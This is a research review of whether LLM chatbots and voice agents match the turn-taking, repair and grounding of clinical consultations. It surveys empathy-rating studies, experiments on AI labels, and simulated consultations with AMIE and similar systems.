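# Can chatbots reproduce the real-time, two-way character of clinical consultations? Evidence from sensitive health conversations

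## What makes a consultation a two-way exchange, and how a chatbot conversation differs

A clinical consultation is a conversation in which a patient and a clinician try to work out what is wrong and what to do about it, each responding to what the other has just said and how they said it. A written form could collect many of the same facts, but it cannot adjust to the person filling it in. A patient who came about headaches may mention heavy drinking only after the doctor has taken the headaches seriously, and a doctor who hears a patient's voice catch may skip the next planned question.

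Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to predict the next word, can now hold conversations about health in writing and speech. How far they reproduce the mutual adjustment between clinician and patient is a narrower question than whether their medical information is correct, and it needs different evidence. Sociologists and linguists have closely studied how human conversation works since the 1970s, and their findings are the standard of comparison.

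### Turns and the time between them

The standard account of how people take turns comes from Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. In their tape recordings of natural talk, people almost always spoke one at a time, and overlaps were common but short. Nobody had fixed in advance who would speak when, for how long or about what.

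In their account, speakers build turns out of units (words, phrases, clauses or sentences) whose ends listeners can predict. At each possible end, if the speaker has picked the next speaker, for instance by asking someone a question, that person should talk. Otherwise anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on, and the same rules apply at the next possible end. A patient therefore has a chance to add something when the doctor finishes a sentence and waits, but loses it if the doctor runs straight on.

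Each turn in a conversation shows how its speaker understood the turn before. Someone who replies with an apology has treated the previous remark as a complaint, and if it was meant as a joke, the other person can now correct the misunderstanding. Sacks and colleagues valued this because it lets researchers check their interpretation against the participants' own. Responsiveness can then be defined as how far a reply depends on, and fits, what the other person has said so far. This is useful for judging chatbots because it can be assessed from a transcript alone.

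Consultations differ somewhat from ordinary conversation. The 1974 paper lists interviews and therapy sessions among the forms of talk with their own turn-taking arrangements, and a clinician usually asks most of the questions. Findings about talk among friends should therefore be applied to consultations with some caution.

People take turns quickly in conversation. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, and found that speakers of all of them avoided overlap and kept silences between turns short. They timed answers to yes/no questions, and the most common gap in every language was between 0 and 200 milliseconds, as quoted in Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets*. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarizes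 the average gap as 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. A later study of 24 languages found a mean of only 59 milliseconds, according to the review *Human turn-taking development*.

These gaps are shorter than the time a person needs to prepare a reply. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, estimate that planning even a single new word takes 600 milliseconds or more. A person who answers after 200 milliseconds must have begun planning while the other was still talking, which means predicting how the sentence would end. Critics of the 1974 account object that people cannot be aiming for "no gap, no overlap", since in the critics' recordings fewer than 1% of speaker changes had a gap of practically zero and about 40% involved some overlap. Levinson and Torreira answer that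 people do not perceive gaps or overlaps shorter than 120 milliseconds, and that overlap takes up less than 5% of the stream of speech. The dispute is about the mechanism behind this timing, and even in the critics' data, 70 to 82% of responses came within half a second.

Because people normally reply quickly, listeners read meaning into slow replies. Silences of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers, and listeners in experiments begin to expect such an answer after about 600 milliseconds. In one recorded phone call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers himself, "Probably not." If a patient takes two seconds to say yes to "Are you managing to take the tablets?", the delay suggests to the doctor that the patient may be having difficulty.

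### Backchannels, repair and grounding

Listeners also contribute while the other person is speaking. They produce backchannels, short signals such as "mm-hm" or a nod that do not take the turn. Clark and Brennan (1991) explain in *Grounding in Communication* that a listener who says "uh huh" is passing up a chance to query what the speaker has said so far, and so implies having understood it. Backchannels also affect the speaker. When experimenters distracted listeners from the content of a personal story, the listeners reacted less and the narrators told their stories worse, especially at the ending.

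When understanding fails, people fix it on the spot, a process called repair. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble, about one every 1.4 minutes. Listeners in every language used the same three kinds of signal: an open request ("Huh?"), a request about one part of the message ("Who?"), and a guess offered for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). They tended to use the most specific kind they could, which spares the other person work. At that rate a nine-minute consultation would contain about six repairs, though the rate may be higher or lower with a doctor than in informal conversation.

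Backchannels and repair are part of grounding, which Clark and Brennan define as the joint effort by which people come to believe that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. A contribution is complete only when the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a backchannel, continued attention, or a next turn that fits. What counts as "well enough" depends on the stakes. The gist is enough in gossip, but more than 70% of callers to a British directory enquiry service repeated the telephone number back to the operator. Instructions for taking a medicine, like telephone numbers, call for more than the gist.

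### What these mechanisms do for a patient

Much of what clinicians mean by good communication depends on these mechanisms. To draw out an unstated concern, the clinician has to ask a question that invites it and then stay silent long enough for the patient to raise it. Patients often convey emotion through delivery, such as a late answer, a laugh in the wrong place or a sentence that trails off, and the clinician has to treat these cues as part of what the patient said. Checking understanding is a form of grounding that requires strong evidence, such as the patient saying in their own words when to come back. Agreeing a plan requires the same evidence, because a patient who answers "mm" to a proposed examination may have accepted it or only heard it.

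In an invented example, a man has been talking to a doctor about tiredness. The doctor asks whether there is anything else, and after a pause the man says, "There's been a bit of, well, blood. When I go. It's probably nothing."

One possible reply is, "Tiredness often comes from poor sleep, stress or low iron. Try to keep regular hours." This is accurate, but it would work equally well if he hadn't mentioned blood. A reply that depends on his turn might be, "Blood when you open your bowels, or when you pass water? And you say it's probably nothing. Has it been worrying you?" The first question is a repair that offers him two readings of "when I go", so he only has to choose one. The rest treats his hedge as a possible sign of fear.

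A third reply falls in between and is harder to score: "Rectal bleeding is often due to piles, but you should have it checked." It is relevant and the advice is sound, so someone grading replies for accuracy might well give it high marks. But the speaker has assumed which kind of bleeding he meant without asking, and has not responded to his worry. Timing matters in the example too, since anyone who had started talking in the pause after "a bit of" might never have heard the word "blood".

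### How a text chatbot answers

A text chatbot works in whole messages. When the user presses send, the software passes the entire conversation to the LLM, which generates one complete reply piece by piece. Nothing more happens until the next message arrives. Rereading the full record gives the LLM an advantage over human memory, because it still has the patient's exact words from twenty minutes earlier, although it may not use them in its reply. This advantage ends with the conversation. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) explains that in assistants that remember their users, software compresses past exchanges into a stored memory, and examines whether what the two parties had settled survives the compression.

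A typed conversation lacks some of the tools of grounding. In 1991, Clark and Brennan compared what face-to-face talk, telephone, video, typed exchange and letters each allow. Typed exchange keeps turns in order and leaves a record to look back at, but the parties can neither see nor hear each other. If the text is sent only when the typist hits return, they also cannot send and receive at the same moment. A chatbot conversation closely fits this description. Neither party can interject an "mm-hm", and a long delay, which could ruin a spoken exchange, does little harm. The patient can also rewrite a message before sending it. That may make an embarrassing sentence easier to write, but the man in the example might then delete "well" and "it's probably nothing", which are signs of his unease.

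Other differences come from the models more than from the medium. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled the grounding moves in logs of people using two services that ran on OpenAI models, and in conversations where a human played the assistant. Users corrected the chatbots in 18% of their turns, against 3% with the human assistant. Users also asked follow-up questions 15.6 times as often as the chatbots did, compared with 1.7 times as often as the human assistant. In 45% of their turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for the human assistant. Like the reply about piles, the typical chatbot reply in these logs assumed a reading of the request and answered at length.

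The figure most likely to be quoted from this study, that LLMs were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, needs careful interpretation because it compares the chatbots with their own users. Those users sought or gave clarification in 6% of turns, and the chatbots did so in 2%. Human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns, but they differed from the chatbots in that their users seldom had to correct them. The models date from before March 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Few of the requests concerned health, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult.

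### How voice systems answer

Timing matters again when the conversation is spoken. Many clinical voice agents use a cascaded design, which Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Patients Cut In* as a chain in which one program turns the patient's speech into text, an LLM writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. The LLM works just as it does in a text chatbot. It receives only the words, because transcription drops the tremor in the voice and the pause before the answer unless someone has built a way to mark them.

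Each step in processing speech takes time. Ellis and colleagues treat about one second as the practical limit for the LLM to start replying. The four small, fast models they tested took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds, not counting the speech programs that run before and after the LLM. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because those can take several seconds to start. A patient on the telephone may therefore hear a weaker model than the one that got the same company's best scores in writing. Interruptions also cause problems. When the patient cuts in, the software stops the audio, and the LLM has to continue from a record that contains its own unfinished sentence. The patient could miss a warning about when to seek help, and how much is lost depends on the kind of interruption.

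Some newer systems take in sound directly but still wait for silence. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Google's experimental AMIE (Video) in simulated video consultations. The system uses three agents so that a fast one can talk while slower ones reason and watch. The talking agent replies after detecting enough silence and stops if the patient interrupts. The average delay was 2.6 seconds, down from 21.4 in an earlier design but still about thirteen times the usual gap between people, and well past the point where a human listener would suspect trouble. Patients may be more tolerant of delays from a machine, so thresholds from human conversation can't establish how such a delay feels to them. A system that waits for silence may also start talking while a patient is hesitating over an embarrassing word.

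Full-duplex models do not have to wait for the other speaker to finish. They process incoming speech while producing their own, so they can start talking, stop, give a backchannel or stay quiet at any moment. How quickly they respond is a poor measure of whether they respond at the right moment. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) modelled human response times according to what the previous speaker was doing. After a question that called for reflection, the typical reply came after 1.9 seconds. Backchannels most often began about 0.2 seconds before the other person had finished. When a speaker had paused but intended to continue, annotators rated the acceptability of silence at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that always replied within 200 milliseconds would match the human average but interrupt anyone who paused to gather courage.

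### What researchers can measure

Daeglau, Getzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Communication*, define interactive communication by four conditions: information flows both ways, each response depends on the other party's, each party is aware of the other, and the timing of the two is linked. A lecture to a nodding audience qualifies, but a loudspeaker announcing a late train to an angry passenger does not. They argue that conversations with chatbots can qualify, partly because people apply social norms to technology that responds to them. That reason concerns the user's behaviour more than the machine's, so mutual awareness remains the least certain condition. Timing is also only loosely linked in a text chat. Because systems can meet the conditions to very different degrees, a yes or no answer is of little use to someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot. The question in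 this report's title is better divided into three things that researchers can measure.

Dialogue quality is how well the conversation as a whole accomplishes the tasks of a consultation, which include gathering the history, explaining, showing empathy and arriving at a plan. Responsiveness is narrower. It is how well each turn follows from the one before, in content and timing. Trust and comfort are what users report about their experience, including whether they felt able to raise difficult subjects. A conversation can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that a clarifying question can make people feel better understood without making the subsequent answer more correct, and may leave them less inclined to check it.

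Three research methods recur in the evidence. Patient actors are people trained to play a patient from a script, so that different clinicians or systems face the same case. This makes comparison fair, but the actors don't have the condition they describe and so have no symptoms of their own to be ashamed of. An Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), long a standard test in medical training, puts clinicians through a series of such cases and scores them on fixed scales. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden human writes replies that the participant believes come from a machine. This lets researchers separate the effect of believing that one is talking to a machine from the effect of what the machine produces. Shaikh and colleagues used human-assistant conversations from a set-up of this kind.

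Several of the OSCE studies draw their questions from the same instruments:

- PACES (Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills) supplies items on clinical skill and manner, including empathy and how well the clinician addresses the patient's concerns.
- PCCBP (Patient-Centered Communication Best Practice) covers the relationship, with items on building rapport and partnership.
- GMCPQ (General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire) asks from the patient's side, for instance how well the doctor assessed and explained the condition.

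Ratings depend as much on who fills in the scale as on the scale itself. In the study by Nagda and colleagues, patient actors answered items from all three scales after each consultation, while a separate panel of doctors rated recordings and transcripts on items from PACES and PCCBP. The doctors rated the AI system higher than the human physicians on empathy, but the actors' ratings showed no significant difference. Studies in real clinics can ask actual patients, who have something at stake but rarely see the same case handled twice.

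Sometimes the rater is another LLM, which can grade thousands of conversations cheaply. Ellis and colleagues checked their LLM rater against two human annotators on 60 dialogues and found agreement of 0.93 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the agent had asked a patient about eye redness after a cataract operation. Agreement on such questions gives little reason to trust an LLM's rating of whether a frightened patient felt heard.

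## Ratings of single written answers, with and without an AI label

The oldest and most common way to compare chatbots with clinicians is to have people rate one written answer from each. Researchers collect a clinician's answer and a model's answer to the same patient question, hide who wrote which, and ask raters to score both. Because each answers only once, the ratings can show how well an answer suits a single message but not what happens when the patient writes back.

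### Reddit questions answered by doctors and by ChatGPT

Later studies followed the design of *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly drew 195 questions posted in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members, where moderators check the credentials of volunteer health professionals. In December 2022 they pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals from a team of five read each question with the physician's and ChatGPT's answers in random order, chose the better answer, and scored both for quality and for "empathy or bedside manner".

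The raters preferred the chatbot's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

The main objection is that the physicians' answers were a weak comparison. They averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot's. Volunteers have little reason to write long answers to strangers, and one reply to a man who feared that a lump on his penis was cancer was mostly advice on where to book an appointment. Length seems to explain part of the result. The preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4% when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and to 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. Ayers and colleagues also acknowledge that the raters were coauthors of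 the paper and that the scales had not been tested beforehand.

One question in the sample resembles the invented example of the man who mentioned blood. Someone had noticed blood after wiping, along with painful swelling and a bad smell. The physician suggested that the cause was an infected cyst and told the person to see a doctor. The chatbot listed haemorrhoids, a fissure, infection and, further down, anal cancer, then recommended an examination and a cold pack. Neither asked the person any questions. Two of the three raters preferred the chatbot's answer, but its empathy score was only 2.00 out of 5, against 1.33 for the physician's.

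### Therapists, newspaper experts and newer models

Later studies have used other clinicians. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public site where licensed therapists answer mental health questions. It paired one therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told that AI might have written some of them.

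The public rated all three models above the therapists on every scale, including clarity, support and respect. Therapist raters mostly did the same, but there were only 23 of them, so this evidence is weaker. The models' answers were longer and more hedged. The therapists' answers scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula, yet raters found the models' answers clearer, so they may have taken "clear" to mean something closer to "thorough". The human answers again came from a public message board, which Wang and colleagues name as their study's most important limitation.

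Newspaper experts are a tougher comparison. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with the psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists who answer readers in the mental health column of the Swedish daily *Dagens Nyheter*. Their answers had a median length of 834 words. The researchers gave GPT-4 twenty earlier columns to draw on and told it to imitate the style. Then 43 licensed clinicians rated its answers to six other letters against the published ones.

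GPT-4 scored higher on sharing the reader's feelings (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and on wanting to help (3.66 against 3.27). Its small leads on scientific quality and on understanding the reader's perspective were not statistically significant. The empathy gap was at most 0.4 points, compared with 1.5 in the Reddit comparison, even though the model was newer and had examples to follow. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole drop to better human answers, but a smaller gap is what one would expect if the volunteers' haste had inflated the first result.

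Clinicians sometimes score higher than chatbots. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers to real questions about drug treatment. Physicians outperformed ChatGPT with shorter answers (a median of 77 words against 186), so length does not guarantee a high score. The evaluators were not told who wrote each answer, but they recognised ChatGPT's in 209 of 210 judgements, so their opinion of AI may have influenced their scores.

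Most of this work tested models from 2022 to 2024. A more recent comparison, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, covers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models had replaced by late 2026. On questions from Reddit, more than 90% of ratings for Gemini were favourable in nine of ten areas. GPT-5 reached that level in seven, but not in empathy, so a newer model does not necessarily come across as warmer. Replies from Reddit physicians drew at least 45% unfavourable ratings in nine areas, a result that reflects the forum as much as physicians.

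### The pooled result

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies of rated empathy from 2023 and 2024. Raters found at least one chatbot more empathic than the human professionals in 13 of the studies and favoured the humans in the other two, both in dermatology. Across the 13 studies with usable data, the chatbots' pooled average score was 0.87 standard deviations above the humans' (the standardised mean difference), or about two points on a ten-point scale. A randomly chosen chatbot answer would have a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a randomly chosen human one.

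The results behind the average varied widely, from 2.08 in favour of GPT-4, on patient complaints, to 0.99 in favour of dermatologists. Almost all of the variation between studies (97%) was beyond what chance would produce. Only one study used a validated questionnaire, the ten-item CARE scale, and its estimate was among the smallest, at 0.15. The others used home-made measures, mostly a single question about empathy. Raters asked a single question may report how much they like the answer in general, whereas ten specific questions make them look for particular things, but one study isn't enough to confirm this.

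*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and reached a similar figure, 1.02. The review covers some of the same studies, including the Reddit comparison, so the two figures are only partly independent. It found no randomised trials of the effect on communication.

### What changes when raters know, or think they know, the author

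In nearly all of these studies, the raters did not know which answers came from AI, whereas patients usually will know or at least suspect. The Swedish clinicians had to guess, and were right 45% of the time, no better than chance. For sharing the reader's feelings, answers they attributed to an expert averaged 4.12 and those they attributed to AI averaged 2.42, a far larger difference than any between the real authors. This does not prove that believing an answer came from AI lowered its score, because a clinician who found an answer cold may have concluded that AI wrote it.

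To separate the two, researchers have to assign the label at random. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, did this with 65 of the Reddit questions and 1,454 American adults. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and was told that either a physician or a chatbot had written the answer, whether or not that was true. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

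| Stated author | Actual author | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Chatbot | Physician | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Empathy ratings differed by about one point depending on the text and about a third of a point depending on the label. Correctly labelled chatbot answers still received higher ratings than correctly labelled physician answers. The physicians' answers were the same hurried forum replies, so fuller ones might well have reversed that order.

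Other experiments asked people about their own troubles. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes one that Yin, Jia and Wakslak published in *PNAS* in 2024. Participants wrote about a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or from AI, labelled as one or the other. The AI replies made them feel more heard, but they felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI, regardless of its actual source.

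Rubin and colleagues followed in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 with nine studies and 6,282 participants. According to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, people found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) adds that, in the same work, the AI label mainly reduced the sense that the sender shared the person's feelings and cared about them. It also reports that participants were willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once. The quality of the human reply can't explain this preference, because it hasn't arrived yet, so people seem to value someone taking the trouble to reply.

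Festor and colleagues also report the main dissenting result on the size of the label effect. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. GPT-4 wrote half of the advice and ordinary people wrote the other half, and it was shown with a human label, an AI label or no label. The label had no significant effect on any rating, and across two experiments they found only limited evidence of a bias against AI. Their results may differ less from those of other studies than this suggests, because GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 for overall quality under the human label and 3.91 under the AI label, a difference in the usual direction that missed the strict threshold they had set. They had also picked the texts that earlier readers thought sounded most human, and the raters were judging advice meant for somebody else.

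### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a label experiment on health advice with 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read three conversations in which a fictional person asked for advice. Each participant saw the same adviser in all three, either a registered nurse answering through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. One person asked about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, another asked whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and a third asked whether to freeze her eggs.

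In the first two conversations, half the participants saw advice that matched common expectations and half saw accurate advice that went against them, such as attributing chest discomfort to acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The advice on egg freezing was neutral, conservative in tone (stressing natural conception and starting a family) or liberal (stressing autonomy).

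Across the first two conversations, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The two AI sources did not differ significantly, so describing an AI as a medical specialist did not significantly raise its credibility. When asked whether the person should follow the advice, participants gave the nurse 3.36 on a four-point scale and the AI sources about 3.2. They also rated the nurse as more competent and more benevolent, though both AI sources scored above the midpoint on each trait.

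Participants rated expected advice as more credible than unexpected advice (3.46 versus 3.12), and the gap was more than twice as wide for chest pain as for cholesterol. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source. Their figures support this for willingness to follow the advice, but message and source had about equal effects on credibility. In a consultation, a patient who hears surprising advice can object, and the clinician can explain. The participants could only watch, so the experiment measured how credible the advice seemed before anyone had addressed their doubts.

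The nurse's advantage persisted in the egg-freezing conversation. Conservative advice scored lower for credibility (3.06) than neutral (3.42) or liberal advice (3.34), regardless of its source. People did not see less political bias in AI advice, although the researchers had expected them to.

Participants who were more sceptical of medicine, for instance because they felt they understood their health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent. The correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13) and the analysis was exploratory. If the correlations hold up, the patients most willing to listen to a medical chatbot may include some whom clinicians find hard to reach.

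These three label experiments all excluded participants who could not identify the stated author. Their results therefore apply to people who noticed the label, and a label in small print in a patient portal might have less effect.

### Rating AI higher and choosing a human

Wang and colleagues' participants rated the models above the therapists, but about three quarters then said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist. About 16% had no preference and 9% moderately preferred an LLM. More than 40% nonetheless said they were likely to use an LLM for such questions. The therapists were more wary. About a quarter would recommend an LLM for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy.

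Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between human and AI replies. In their first study, 152 participants imagined painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source. Across four studies, participants chose the human deck significantly more often, but they rated the AI replies higher and said those replies made them feel more heard. Students wrote the human replies in the first study, while the third used a selected set that included replies from trained crisis responders. In the fourth, participants sought replies about their own experiences.

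These findings are compatible if people want a reply to be well worded and to come from a person. Ratings of the text measure how well worded it is. A patient deciding whom to tell about a miscarriage may care more about whether a person is replying. But when patients are ashamed of the subject, it can be a relief that no person is involved.

### From one answer to a consultation

It is hard to infer from these ratings how chatbots would perform in a consultation, partly because length and polish raise scores. In a study of breast reconstruction questions that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than the clinicians' on empathy, but its brief answers did not differ significantly from theirs. In speech, a 200-word turn would last well over a minute and give the patient no chance to speak. However, length does not explain all of AI's advantage. In *AI outperforms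 humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, AI replies created more closeness than human replies of roughly the same length, provided that participants thought a human had written them. The AI replies contained more self-disclosure, even though the AI had no personal experiences to disclose.

Polished wording can also hide an answer's poor fit with the question. Chatbot sympathy tends to follow a template, as the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) indicates. Ruben and colleagues reprint a question from a 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta and had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. ChatGPT said that it was sorry, called the anxiety understandable, explained the condition and suggested a mental health professional, but never mentioned the figure. The physician explained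 that the figure described people who never get treatment, and added, "YOU are not a statistic." The physician's answer is clearly more responsive. This is only one case, however, and across all 65 questions trained coders found more signs of personal attention and active listening in the chatbot's answers than in the physicians'.

Ruben and colleagues also excluded the 12 of the original 195 exchanges in which the answer asked for more information, because such an answer implies that the conversation continues. This rule is sensible for comparing finished answers, but it removes answers from clinicians who were trying to start a two-way exchange. The design also does not penalize the tendency Shaikh and colleagues saw in chatbot logs to assume a meaning and answer at length, because nobody can reply that the assumption was wrong.

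Finally, the rater is seldom the person in distress. In all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters were observers who had neither asked nor answered the questions. Observers and participants can disagree, as the doctors and the patient actors did over the empathy of AMIE (Video). The experiments by Yin and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues are useful here because some participants received replies about their own lives, though not from a clinician.

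Defenders of the design answer that much care now happens in writing. Ayers and colleagues cite a 1.6-fold rise in electronic messages from patients after the COVID-19 pandemic began, each adding 2.3 minutes of work. A worried patient who writes at night may get one short reply or none, so a full, kind answer is an improvement. Howcroft and colleagues concede that text is still a small part of healthcare, but argue that the ratings apply to written care.

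This answer supports using LLMs to draft replies that a clinician checks, as Ayers and colleagues proposed. It is a weaker defence of the evidence, because a message to one's own doctor draws on a shared history that a forum post lacks. Clinicians answered their own patients with access to the records in only two of the 15 studies. In one, on internal medicine messages, raters favoured GPT-4 by 0.48 standard deviations. In the other, they favoured the dermatologists over GPT-3.5 by 0.99 standard deviations. Labelling is also a problem for drafted replies. Ruben and colleagues consider it an ethical duty to tell patients when a chatbot helped to write a message, but their results suggest that patients who are told will find the message less empathic.

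## Simulated consultations with patient actors

In a simulated consultation, unlike in the comparisons of single written replies, the patient can respond, and the physician or AI system has to ask questions to get the facts. Google has tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) this way in a series of studies, first over typed chat and, by August 2026, over live video. Most of the researchers work for Google, so they were testing their employer's systems.

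### AMIE in typed chat

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, built the first version of AMIE on PaLM 2, an LLM from 2023. They trained it partly on about 89,000 transcripts of real clinic visits, after deleting notes of laughter and other sounds. They also had copies of AMIE play doctor and patient while another copy criticised the doctor's performance, and trained AMIE on the resulting conversations. The real visits averaged about 150 turns and the simulated ones 21, so much of AMIE's training involved far less back-and-forth than a clinic visit. Before each reply, AMIE summarised the information it had, listed possible diagnoses and missing facts, drafted an answer and then revised it for accuracy and empathy.

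The study used 159 scenarios, 20 primary care physicians and 20 patient actors in Canada and India. For each scenario, an actor had text chats with a physician and with AMIE, in random order, for up to 20 minutes each. Nobody told the actors which was which, and both sides had instructions not to reveal whether they were human. Three specialist physicians then rated the transcripts for each case.

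The actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 25 of 26 items, including listening, explaining, empathy and trustworthiness. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to few conversations. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 items, and its diagnoses were more accurate.

When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the physicians' transcripts, it diagnosed about as accurately as it had from its own conversations, and more accurately than the physicians, so its better diagnoses did not come from better questioning. The actors also wrote a similar number of words to AMIE and to the physicians, in a similar number of turns, although AMIE wrote much more than the physicians did. AMIE and the physicians were about equal at drawing out the patient's story, which is the more interactive half of the task.

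### The objection about typing

The physicians had to consult by typed chat, a format they rarely use. Physicians usually hold remote consultations by telephone or video, and use text for prescription refills or test results. Those in the study had two practice sessions, while Google had trained AMIE for this format. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that losing voice and gesture may have put the clinicians at an unfair disadvantage. They also suspect that AMIE's longer, more structured replies gave the impression of more time spent on the patient, the same problem that affected the ratings of forum answers. They defend the format by arguing that most people who use LLMs do so by typing. That makes the study a reasonable test of typed chat, but it doesn't show how AMIE would compare with physicians who could talk to their patients.

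Nagda and colleagues later measured the handicap in a pilot for their video study. Actors took 20 cases to a newer AMIE and to physicians by text, by audio and by video, and an LLM scored each consultation against a checklist for the case:

| Average checklist score | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 72% | 74% | 80% |
| Physicians | 56% | 67% | 69% |

Physicians gained 11 points when they could speak instead of type, while AMIE gained one. AMIE's lead shrank from 17 points to 7, then grew to 11 once both could see the patient. The physicians' score for taking a history rose from 58% by text to 78% by audio, level with AMIE's, but their score for communication and education hardly changed. Typing seems to have hampered their questioning more than their explanations. These figures are rough, because there were only 20 cases and the scorer came from the same family of models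 as AMIE, but they suggest that the typed format explained a good part of AMIE's lead, though not all of it.

### The first video consultations

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) tested an intermediate version of AMIE, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, that let actors upload photographs of skin conditions, heart tracings and medical documents. Across 105 scenarios, specialists rated it above primary care physicians on 7 of 9 items about handling these materials and on 29 of 32 other items. The conversations were still typed, so the objection about format applies too.

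Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested a system called AI co-clinician in spoken video consultations. The system has a Talker, which converses with the patient, and a Clinical Planner, which tracks symptoms, possible diagnoses and what remains to be asked. Between October 2025 and February 2026, ten hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) played the patients in 20 scenarios. The researchers chose residents because imitating physical signs takes medical knowledge. The residents played each scenario with AI co-clinician, the same system without its Planner, OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime, and one of three senior physicians. They also scored the 120 encounters, 30 of each kind.

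The physicians earned 85% of the points on checklists written for each case, compared with 69% for AI co-clinician, 35% for GPT-Realtime and 25% for the version without a Planner. AI co-clinician matched the physicians only in judging how urgently the patient needed care, where both scored 92%. It scored lower than the physicians in examining the patient (51% against 73%), checking for warning signs (67% against 87%) and setting out treatment (69% against 88%).

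The residents also gave the physicians 92.5% for empathy and AI co-clinician 72.5%. Adding the Planner had raised the checklist score by 44 points but the empathy score by only 13, so it evidently improved the medical content much more than the warmth of the conversation. Empathy was also the one general measure on which AI co-clinician did not significantly beat GPT-Realtime.

However, planning can help an agent respond to earlier turns. In one session about myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, the agent asked about several symptoms at once and the patient did not mention chewing. The Planner kept that question open, and the agent returned to it four turns later. When the patient stopped to ask about the disease, the Planner added an explanation to its goals and moved the next test after it. Shah and colleagues chose these extracts to illustrate the Planner's benefits,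 so they don't show how often it worked this well.

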